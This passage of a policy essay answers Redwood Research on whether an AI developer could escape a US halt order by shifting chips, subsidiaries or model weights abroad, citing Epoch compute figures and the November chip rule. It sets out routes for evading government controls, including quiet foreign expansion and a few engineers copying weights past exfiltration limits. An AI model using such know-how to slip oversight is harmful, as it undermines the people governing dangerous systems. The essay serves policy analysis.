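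Critics reply that the government is less determined in practice. It has allowed some advanced chips to go to China, encouraged American companies to build in the Gulf, and took more than a year to act against Megaspeed. About a week after BIS issued the November rule, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, and ChinaTalk regards enforcement of the rule as uncertain. Redwood Research answers that chip sales benefit American companies and can be stopped later if they prove unwise, whereas a company that has left is hard to bring back and its departure benefits hardly anyone at home. This argument is persuasive for an open departure, which nobody in Washington would have a commercial reason to defend, but less persuasive for a company that adds a data centre abroad every few months and describes this as expansion.

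### Capacity that is already abroad

Redwood Research had found no good estimates of where each developer's computing power is. Epoch's figures support Redwood's argument in the case of a company that wants to stay competitive, because the 65,000 to 115,000 chips that might be free abroad are between 4% and 10% of what OpenAI or Anthropic uses. American companies also control much of the compute outside the United States. If they run 56% of the 18% that is in neither the United States nor China, the US government can reach about 82% of the world's AI compute through its territory or American companies. Five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

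But by the same figures, there may be enough chips abroad to finish one run. Redwood Research's test is whether the company could keep its lead. A government that thought the model dangerous would care whether anyone finished training it, even if the company then went bankrupt.

Epoch estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is comparable to a large developer's fleet. Many buyers moved these chips over several years, in shipments too small to make the news. A well-known company would find it much harder to move its whole fleet in a month. Still, the total shows that American chip controls have leaked enough to matter.

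### Leaving before there is an order

The move in the scenario is slow because it starts on the day of the order. A developer that expected an order could prepare for years beforehand, and much of its preparation would be lawful. It could open a laboratory in London, put a Norwegian subsidiary in charge of a data centre, and train some of its models there from the start.

The November rule makes it easier to move the hardware. It exempts American companies' sites from the new licence, subject to monthly reports, and sets no limit on the number of chips. A company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents could put a tenth of them, or 170,000, abroad, which is more than the run in the scenario needs. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which limited computing abroad, would have allowed that many.

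Redwood Research expects a gradual move to provoke a backlash too, and cites the Biden administration's limit as evidence of political will. That evidence has weakened, because BIS never enforced the limit and removed it in November 2026, and the current administration treats American data centres abroad as a success. Officials could see from the monthly reports where new chips were going, but not why.

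A company that had prepared like this could restart its run within days of an order. It would still have American directors, investors and bank accounts, so the halt order would apply to its foreign sites until it cut those ties. If it cut them first, Washington would notice, and Redwood Research's argument would apply again. The government's best chance to act is therefore when a developer with large foreign sites starts to change its ownership or headquarters. If a foreign buyer was involved, the government could use its existing procedure for reviewing foreign purchases of American companies.

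### Weights that a few people take

Redwood Research says that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal. That is true for employees who take it without permission, because stealing trade secrets is a crime, but it is less clear for the company itself, because no published control covers a model's weights. Sending the weights abroad would become illegal only if the company received a letter like the one to Anthropic or the president issued an emergency order.

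A few engineers with a copy of the weights would be much easier for a host country to accept than a whole company. They would need only a few dozen chips to run the model, and could keep refining it with a few hundred more. Engineers already move freely between countries, and the founders of the French developer Mistral came from Meta and Google's DeepMind. With a foreign government's backing, the group would not need customers or American banks.

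As Redwood Research argues, they could not keep up with the frontier for long, because they would have no large cluster to train the next model and the people who stayed home would know as much as they did. But their copy would be as capable as on the day they left, and a model that finds flaws in software does not need to be the best in the world to be useful to a hacker.

Developers guard against this kind of theft. Anthropic said in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its most sensitive weights, so that a large transfer takes long enough for someone to notice. Such limits can stop a handful of employees, but they would not stop a company whose own managers ordered the copy.
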